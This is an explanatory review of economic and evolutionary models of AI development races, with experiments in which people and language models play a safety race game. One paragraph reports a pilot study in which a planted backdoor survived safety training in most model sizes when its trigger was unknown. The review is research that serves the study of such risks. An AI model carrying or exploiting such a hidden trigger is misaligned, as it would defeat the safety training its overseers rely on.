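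A hub adds up its payoffs from all its races, so it can earn a lot and attract many imitators. A safe hub gains when its neighbours copy it, whereas an unsafe hub does well only until they do, because it then gets the poor payoff of races between unsafe labs. The safe hub's advantage depends on hubs earning more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each lab's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results are close to those of the original model.

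They also make some of the best-connected labs, or hubs, permanently safe. In a short race with a 50% risk, converting a few hubs makes many other labs safe too. In a long race, converting only the largest hub (0.1% of the labs) is usually enough to make every lab safe. This happens even at a risk of 10%, where the labs would earn more by being unsafe.

This result gives some support to Anthropic's hope for a race to the top, since one prominent lab can spread good practice by example. But there are only a few leading AI companies, and nearly all of them compete with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network of a thousand labs. The result probably applies better to the many smaller firms that build on AI and watch what a few large companies do.

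### Releasing early to win customers

In the race model, safety puts a lab at a disadvantage in every round. Labs often have to decide whether to release a finished system now or test it for longer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study this choice in *AI Safety and Competition*, using a model with two equal firms and two periods.

Each system has a probability λ of being unsafe. A firm that releases a safe system and has the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release and costs the firm L in liability. The firm can then withdraw it without further harm. A firm that waits spends the first period on beta testing (trials before public release). A test catches an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one.

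If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives, where k is more than half. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to the data that users generate, the use of better internal models to build the next one, and the cost to customers of switching. The two systems may have the same flaws because developers build them in similar ways. The correlation ρ between their flaws runs from 0 for independent flaws to 1 for identical ones.

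In this example, a safe system earns a profit of 100 and an unsafe one incurs a liability of 450. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, ρ is 0.5, k is 65%, testing is perfect, and the two periods count equally. Releasing early loses 10 on average in the first period, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 = −10. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
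|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| **Firm releases early** | 44.8 | 39.0 |

Both firms would do best if they both waited. But each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both end up with 39 instead of 44. Releasing early brings an extra 15% of the market if both systems turn out to be safe, which has a 72% chance. The expected gain is therefore 0.72 × 15, or 10.8, slightly more than the expected loss of 10.

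With a smaller first-mover advantage, the same choice becomes a stag hunt. If k is 60%, the extra market share is worth only 7.2, which is not enough to justify releasing early alone. But two firms that release early together split the first-period market and lose only 5 each, so each will release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release early, a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If k is 55%, both firms wait.

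An early release is more attractive when the firms use similar technology. With k back at 65%, the extra market share is worth 9.6 if the firms' flaws are independent and 12 if they are identical. A head start is more valuable when flaws are shared because two safe systems are more likely to compete in the second period. Moving from independent to identical flaws changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

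### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Firms can also delay release longer than would maximize their joint profits. If their systems have the same flaws, one firm's release reveals whether the other's system is safe, so each would like its rival to release first.

Suppose flaws are identical, tests catch only 70% of unsafe systems, liability is 600 and k is 55%. The chance that the systems are unsafe is still 20%.

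| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 9.4 | 36.0 |
| **Firm releases early** | 4.0 | 20.0 |

Waiting is now better whatever the rival does. A firm that waits while its rival releases can collect 45% of the market for a system it knows to be safe, and it can stay out if the rival's system fails. If both wait, they earn 18.8 between them, compared with 40 if at least one releases early. They earn less when both wait because the tests are unreliable. If the systems are unsafe, there is a 51% chance that at least one firm will miss the flaw and release anyway.

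The public may benefit from more caution than is best for the firms. In this example, if customers gain as much from a safe system as the firms earn, early release is worse for society when a catastrophe would cost more than about 1,630, roughly 16 times the profit from a safe system. Choi and colleagues find that early release by both firms is the worse outcome for society whenever the harm is large enough and the two periods are weighted about equally.

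Choi and colleagues would make each firm liable for a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit. If customers get half the total benefit of a safe system, the firm would pay for half the harm. This aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but either firm may still rush to get ahead of the other. They therefore also suggest weakening first-mover advantages, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

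That remedy is hard to reconcile with their assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe system, since nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. An early release is also harder to justify if the damage continues after the firm discovers the flaw, because the firm learns about the danger too late to avoid it.

### How the cost of safety changes

Choi and colleagues leave out what firms spend to make their systems safer. That cost may rise or fall as AI becomes more capable. In the forum post *safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt measures the safety tax as the total a developer must have spent on safety to avoid danger at a given level of capability, relative to what it has spent on capability.

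Some problems need solving only once. Engineers learned to make buildings from fire-resistant materials and could use the same materials in much larger buildings. Other problems keep returning, as in computer security, where new software creates new weaknesses. Many fall in between, with one large problem to solve and then a smaller amount of work that never ends.

Suppose a lab has spent 1,000 on capability and 50 on safety, a tax of 5%. If its solution still works when capability spending reaches 10,000, the tax falls to 0.5%. If the lab has to increase safety spending in proportion, the tax stays at 5%.

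Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak in the middle of a technology's development. A weak system needs little protection, and a mature one can use methods already worked out. In between, a developer has to both do the research and put it into practice. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Competitors will find a high tax hard to meet, and harder still if it rises suddenly, because after a jump in capability almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while.

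The size of the tax also affects how labs compete. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that a higher tax gives developers more reason to proceed unsafely. In the race model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power reduces safety if the effort needed to make a system safe rises steeply enough with its performance.

There are few measurements of how that effort grows. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) assumes that it is proportional to N^α, where N is model size. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For one set of text classifiers, the computing power needed to keep the attack success rate below 10% grew with an α of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computing power.

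Canale also ran a pilot on language models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size. For reducing the risky attitudes that models stated, α was 0.48. For sycophancy, the estimate was 0.89, which was too uncertain to show whether the effort grew more slowly than model size. The pilot also tested a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but otherwise it survived safety training in four of the five model sizes.

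These results are encouraging for problems that developers can already see. But they come from a preprint by a single author, who makes no claim about the most advanced models, and results from small models can be misleading. Suppose one problem takes 10 × N^0.5 units of effort and another takes N^1.2, where N is the model's size. At a size of 1, the first makes up 91% of the total effort, and the total grows about half as fast as the model in percentage terms. At a size of 100, the second makes up 72% and the total grows as fast as the model, so a lab that extrapolated from small models would budget too little.

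### When early work lowers later costs

Early investment pays best when a solution carries over to later systems. Suppose a lab can spend 20 to solve a problem now or 60 to solve it in a hurry when the tax peaks. With a 10% discount rate and no risk of dropping out, spending early is worthwhile even if the peak is 11 years away. If the lab also has only an 80% chance each year of staying in the race, as in the break-even example, the peak has to come within three years for early spending to be worthwhile. If the early solution also has only a 50% chance of working on the later system, the peak has to come within a year.

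Early safety work is easier to justify if it sets the lab back only slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data. The method needs no new algorithm and adds to the effect of later safety training. The paper reports only a marginal effect on the model's general capabilities. A lab could make up for a setback that small even if it expected the race to end soon.

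Cotton-Barratt points out, however, that some safety research may only be possible once systems reach a particular level of capability, and that some needs time for people to think, which extra money may not shorten. If the tax does peak near superintelligence, labs would have to do this research when the prize was close. In Han and colleagues' model, a lab that stops to do it is most likely to lose at that point.

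## How rivals respond when one lab slows down

A lab that stops for safety research near the end of a race loses less if its rivals slow down too. Two economic models from 2026 examine whether they would. In the first, a firm that can bind itself to caution makes its competitors more cautious. In the second, rivals slow only a little and sometimes speed up, so restraint achieves far more when a rule binds every lab.

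### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

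A simpler example, with invented figures and equations that are not the paper's own, shows how this can happen. Each of N equal firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, while a catastrophe costs every firm 1. No firm minds waiting. In equilibrium, each firm chooses

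x = (N − 1) ÷ (3N − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

A firm's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens half the time with two firms and a fifth of the time with five. More rivals also make speed more useful, since going 1% faster raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% with two firms and 0.8% with five.

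In the example, firms expect to lose once more than three of them are racing. With four, each expects to lose 0.09. A firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.25, even if the other three eased off to the level of a three-firm race, because a catastrophe would still hit it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their own model, above which firms no longer expect to gain from AGI but expect to lose, and race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

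*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also has a "suicide region" where players race at an expected loss, but there the number of players is fixed at two. Here, new entrants can push an industry into racing at an expected loss, and how many it takes depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss from a catastrophe were half the value of the prize, the critical number in the example would be four firms. If the loss were twice the value of the prize, three firms would already be too many.

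In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more chips or money always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the danger if there are fewer competitors than the critical number, but increases it if there are more. With few competitors, firms can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

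### Why a commitment can slow a rival

With two firms in the same example, suppose that Firm 1 halves its spending on speed, from 20% of its resources to 10%.

| | Firm 1's speed share | Firm 2's speed share | Chance of catastrophe | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Firm 1 slows, Firm 2 doesn't respond | 10% | 20% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
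| Firm 1 slows, Firm 2 responds | 10% | 15% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Firm 1 breaks its promise | 18% | 15% | 17% | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Firm 2 slows down out of self-interest. It is now more likely to win, so its own precautions matter more, and it has less to fear from losing because Firm 1's AGI would be safer. Because Firm 2 also slows down, Firm 1 makes a small gain from its restraint instead of a loss. Firm 1 could still slow down too much, since cutting its speed share to 5% would leave it with a payoff of 0.18, less than it had at the start.

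The last row shows why the promise has to be credible. Once Firm 2 has slowed down, Firm 1 does better by speeding up again, and if Firm 2 expects that, it won't slow down. A commitment is credible when rivals believe it because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt the firm that made it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that ways to make such commitments can improve welfare in some environments. So can a cautious public project, even though it adds a competitor, because it can make private firms more careful.

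A firm that can't commit to limits on its own may ask the government to impose them on every firm. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita believes this helps explain why AI companies call for regulation while they invest billions in the race. Shared limits can serve a company's interests as well as the public's because they free the company from the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

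### What a month's delay costs a lab

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates how much safer a one-month delay must make the world for a lab to accept it. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, uses another 5% for safety, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all of the labs.

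The main scenario has three labs. If they avoid a catastrophe, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Luck plays a large part in who wins. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Waiting gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The value of a month, V, is how much cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer. A lab's hurdle is the smallest V at which it will accept the delay.

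Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so no lab's chance of winning changes. The only loss comes from receiving their payoffs a month later, which lowers the payoffs' value by 0.25% at Gan's discount rate, so the hurdle is 0.25%.

A lab that waits alone has the same 0.25% cost, and its chance of winning the prize also falls. The fall is

0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1.67 percentage points,

where 0.075 is the contest's sensitivity to a month's head start. With a prize of 3B, this costs the lab 0.05B. Its expected payoff if there is no catastrophe is 2B (its own business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize), so it loses 2.5%. Adding the discounting gives a total cost of 2.75%.

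The lab also gets less safety in return, because only one of the three labs has slowed down and cumulative hazard falls by a third of V. The lab accepts the delay only if V ÷ 3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

For any number of labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the contest's sensitivity and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. Gan divides it into three parts.

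| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

The hazard externality, the danger to rivals that a lab ignores, also increases how much the contest adds to the hurdle. The lab loses 2.5% by falling behind, but its own delay gains it only a third of V, so the contest adds three times as much to the hurdle as it would if the lab gained all of V.

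### Racing and a common rule

In Gan's scenario, V falls as the labs slow down, and they settle at the speed where V equals their hurdle. The next table gives the results. The 37 months in its second row comes from the paper's formula for arrival times.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
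| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is less extreme than it looks, because the model doubles each lab's computing power every six months. By month 69, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than all it had at the start. Even so, the labs do almost no capability research in the early years, and most of the benefit depends on them waiting that long. A shared rule that allowed a delay of only one year would leave the chance of catastrophe at nearly 50%.

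Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and a common rule to the contest, though its share depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk, but the contest accounts for only 39% if the hazard externality is removed first. Because each makes the other worse, no single figure cleanly separates their effects.

A common rule would also need enforcement to hold, because each lab would still gain by speeding up when all were going slowly. Unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the labs in Gan's model cannot deter one another from speeding up by threatening to race again.

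### One lab's restraint

The table shows what happens when one of the three labs slows down and the other two choose their best responses. Each row holds the slower lab's research share at a different level. The last column, calculated from Gan's payoff formula, compares that lab's payoff with what it gets when all three race.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk if one lab slows | Catastrophe risk under a common rule at that share | Share of the common rule's risk reduction | Change in the restrained lab's payoff |
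|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | −21% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | −4% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | −2% |

If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But that lab finishes about four years after its rivals and has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize, so it loses a fifth of its expected payoff. The rivals each see their payoff more than double, because the world is safer and they have one fewer serious competitor.

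A milder slowdown reduces the lab's payoff much less, by about 2% at a research share of 10%, and the risk still falls by seven points. A lab that cared even slightly about the public would accept that exchange. One that cared only about its own payoff would slow down voluntarily only if its rivals slowed enough in response, as Firm 2 does in the earlier example.

### When rivals slow and when they speed up

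When one lab falls far behind, the other two slow down because each has more to lose in a catastrophe. With their chances of winning nearly even, a month's delay lowers each one's chance by about 1.88 percentage points, up from 1.67, which is a reason to hurry. But with a prize of 3B, each lab's expected payoff also rises from 2B to 2.5B. The loss from a month's delay therefore falls from 2.5% of that payoff to 2.25%, which lowers each lab's hurdle from 8.25% to about 7.5%.

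The result can reverse if the prize is smaller. If the prize were worth only 0.5B, winning would add little to what a lab stood to lose. The hurdle for each of the other two labs would rise from 2.9% to 3.0%, and they would speed up.

When one of N equal labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π ÷ B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the prize, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be more than half of the industry's total value with three labs, two-thirds with four, and three-quarters with five. Gan's main scenario is exactly on the boundary, so rivals ignore a slight slowdown by one lab and respond only to a large one.

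Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan that one lab's commitment will slow the others. The two models' results are closest when there are two labs. With more labs, Gan's condition is harder to meet, and a commitment that would slow a single rival could encourage several rivals to compete harder for the prize.

A lab can also slow down by delaying the release of a finished system. In Choi and colleagues' model, one lab's delay makes its rival more willing to wait if labs learn more from testing than from watching a rival's product in use. If they learn more from the rival's product, the delay removes a reason to wait. Labs rush when systems have a low chance of being unsafe and wait for each other when the chance is higher. At still higher levels of risk, neither lab wants to release early, and competition no longer distorts their timing.

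### The number of competitors

Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which preceded his joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, reaches the opposite conclusion about adding competitors. It assumes that each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins every player. The danger depends only on the least restricted version.

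In Polborn's model, a player that is more careful than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match its rivals'. Everyone ends up at the same level of restriction, and the player who most wants to win determines how safe that level can be. Polborn's main example of caution is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Faced with the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. In the model, that attitude would not make the world safer unless the most eager player shared it.

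Moving first can still help. When all players choose at once, having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player who expects the others to be reckless gains nothing by being careful. When they choose one after another, only the safest equilibrium survives. An early, visible act of restraint can therefore prevent recklessness that arises only because players expect it of each other, but it can't reduce the most eager player's desire to win.

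The next table compares the effect of adding labs in three models. The figures for Polborn's model assume that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and that a small advantage in power is very likely to decide the contest. The second column of figures comes from the example in which speed and safety share one budget.

| Labs | Polborn's model | Speed and safety example | Gan's model |
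|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 20% | 53% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 38% | 29% | 81% |

The models measure risk in different situations, so only the direction of change in each column can be compared. The figures for Polborn's model are the lowest risks at which no lab gains by loosening its restrictions. His own formula gives 32% for five labs, but it only ensures that no lab gains from a small change. At 32%, a lab would still gain by making its technology 6% more powerful. A lone developer in his model takes no risk, so the risk comes from competition, but it is higher with two labs than with five.

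The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much danger a lab adds by becoming less careful. In Polborn's model, a lab that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk of catastrophe by the same amount however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a little extra power is also less likely to beat all of them, so the lab gains less from recklessness. In the example with one budget, a firm's carelessness does harm only if the firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. Gan divides the hazard equally among the labs, so each lab's share also shrinks as more labs enter.

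Gan tests the case where each lab instead adds the same danger regardless of how many others there are. The hurdle for a racing lab then falls from 8.3% with three labs to 7.5% with five, so each lab slows down. Total risk still rises in his calculations because more labs can cause a catastrophe. This assumption is probably closer to real AI development, since a lab can lose control of a system in training whether or not it would have won the race.

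### More safety work without a limit on speed

In Gan's scenario, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% still leaves a 53.6% risk of catastrophe, partly because the labs race faster once safety work makes speed less dangerous. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. If they had kept it at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab's hurdle stays at 8.3% and the race does not slow down. Its audits can still lower the risk if they lead labs to do more or better safety work. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at the original pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their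 research share to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Making the Accord's controls legally binding would not change this, because the law would still let each lab choose its own speed. However, Gan does not model the audits, which could slow a lab if an auditor's objections delayed a training run.

Besides a common rule, Gan finds that sharing research could slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them equally, and none could get ahead. Each would then bear the full danger of its own research, and the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. This would require more sharing than releasing open-weight models, which Choi and colleagues suggest as a way to weaken first-mover advantages. A lab that published its findings a few months late, or kept some of them private, would still have a reason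 to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

### What Gan's figures rest on

Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the contest's sensitivity to a head start at whatever value makes that their best choice. The 8.3% hurdle therefore shows how sensitive the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that real labs face a contest that sensitive. If the contest were half as sensitive, the labs would use only 8% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, they would use 95%, and the risk would be 81%.

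The method also fails for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no level of sensitivity would make a 50% research share the labs' best choice. When Gan keeps the sensitivity from his main scenario and shortens the period to 12 months, the labs race even faster, with a 95% research share.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies by judgment for a worked example. Gan also tries a risk of 25%. A racing lab's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times at 75% risk. A common rule still helps a great deal, reducing the risk to 3.8%, but the contest explains less than half of the difference, averaged over both orders of calculation. Surveys of AI researchers give lower median estimates of the risk, from 5% to 10%. If the risk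 is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs race faster than Gan assumes, even with no prize for finishing first.

Labs in the model also cannot choose how much to spend on safety, which limits what we can learn from it about whether that spending pays. Gan fixes the safety share because his labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. If they could choose, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety and lose nothing by it. A real lab that did this would lose sales it needs to pay for its next model.

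## Experiments with people and language models playing race games

Economic models of an AI race require assumptions about how labs respond to danger and to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han measured those responses by having people run imaginary companies for real money. A month later, a second study had language models play the same game.

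### A race for two players

Domingos and Han adapted the game from the race model by Han and colleagues. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time. Each participant earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

Each player ran a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The players then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points.

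Players also earned points in each round. The table gives one player's points.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

In each round, choosing Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At the end of the race, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. A player who loses the race faces no setback and keeps the points from each round.

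Suppose a player is sure to win a nine-round race and has about 110 points at stake. One more Unsafe choice raises the chance of a setback by 1.1 percentage points if the maximum risk is 10%, and by 10 percentage points if it is 90%. The expected loss is about 1.2 points in the first case and 11 in the second, so the immediate gain of 1.4 points exceeds it only when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60% or 90%, another Unsafe choice is worthwhile only if it helps the player win, or if the player is going to lose anyway.

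### How players responded to the delayed cost

The next table compares what two players could expect from a nine-round race with what people actually chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

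Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts the payoff from constant Unsafe play by three quarters, yet players chose Unsafe just as often. Domingos and Han preregistered this comparison and expected more caution at 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had a 33% chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a 51% chance in the 90% group. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation, because players had to pass a comprehension test and saw their current risk on screen in every round.

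Some Unsafe play makes sense even at the highest risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins outright instead of tying. At a maximum risk of 90%, that raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. But this cannot explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time, since one Unsafe choice is enough to win and any more would only add to the risk.

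People did choose Unsafe more often at a risk of 10%, which suggests that they noticed a large difference in the delayed loss. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant when Domingos and Han controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. They had added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

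Attitudes to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

Because the planned tests found nothing, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made after the first round. The clearest pattern was that players tended to match their rivals. In the paper's fullest regression, a player who was roughly level with the rival and had just chosen Safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

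First choices mattered somewhat less. People who began with Unsafe had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, depending on which other variables the regression included.

After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. Domingos and Han call this a fear of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. But a trailing player has a reason to speed up even without fear, because Unsafe is the only way to catch up and carries no risk of a setback for a player who fails to catch up.

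This result is fragile. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice. It also depends on the previous round. In the same regression, after both players had chosen Unsafe, the player in front was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler version that estimates one average effect of position, leaders also chose Unsafe slightly more often.

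One reason may be that Unsafe choices put players in the lead. Someone who likes to move fast will often be ahead and will also often choose Unsafe, which hides any tendency of leaders to relax. The experiment can't separate the effect of being ahead from a player's preference for speed, and Domingos and Han warn that their results show only associations. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

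The evidence that players match their rivals' choices has a similar weakness. In the researchers' preplanned regression, which accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often throughout, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of a player choosing Unsafe by only 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Even the fullest regression explains little of the variation between choices.

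Other research makes both effects more believable. People often copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Trailing competitors take more risks in sport, according to *Risk-taking, loss aversion, and performance feedback in dynamic and heterogeneous tournaments*, which cites weightlifters who attempt heavier weights when just behind the leader. In *Rank among Peers during Game Competition*, adolescent males who knew they were losing a game made riskier choices than those who knew they were winning.

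### A model with four strategies

To explain the pattern, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three of them, Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe, come from the model by Han and colleagues. The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, copies the rival just as Conditionally Safe does, but starts with Unsafe. They added it after seeing many people start with Unsafe and then respond to what their rival did.

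When players reliably copy higher earners, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and take the whole prize.

Conditionally Safe does well at 90% partly because losers face no setback under the game's rules. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Over nine rounds it collects 16.6 points at no risk. A player who matched the rival from the start would tie and expect only 6.8 points.

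This version of the model predicts that 99%, 98% and 2% of choices will be Unsafe at risk levels of 10%, 60% and 90%, which are far sharper differences than the experiment found. To fit the data, Domingos and Han had to make imitation almost random, so that a player copies someone who earns 10 points more only 52% of the time. The fitted model correctly predicts more Unsafe play at 10% risk than at 60% or 90%. But if people picked among the four strategies at random, half of all choices would be Unsafe, so a model with this much noise would be fairly close to the observed figures anyway. The fit shows that the four strategies are compatible with what people did, but it is weak evidence that people used them.

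### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Domingos, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They compared the choices of 420 model players, 60 per model, with those of 340 people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it less often than people did, at 22% and 33%, while all three Gemini models chose it more often. The next table shows the rates by maximum risk for people and for the five models with published figures.

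| Maximum risk | People (from round 2) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Unlike people, the Gemini models chose Unsafe steadily less often as the delayed cost rose. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is close to the best two cooperating players can do.

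GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices seemed to depend much less on its rival's last move. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, that move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%.

People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns. People's records appeared in all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Running one model sixty times is therefore a poor substitute for testing sixty people.

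It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Adding a card that spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice raised how often it chose Unsafe from 52% to 61%, although the game was the same.

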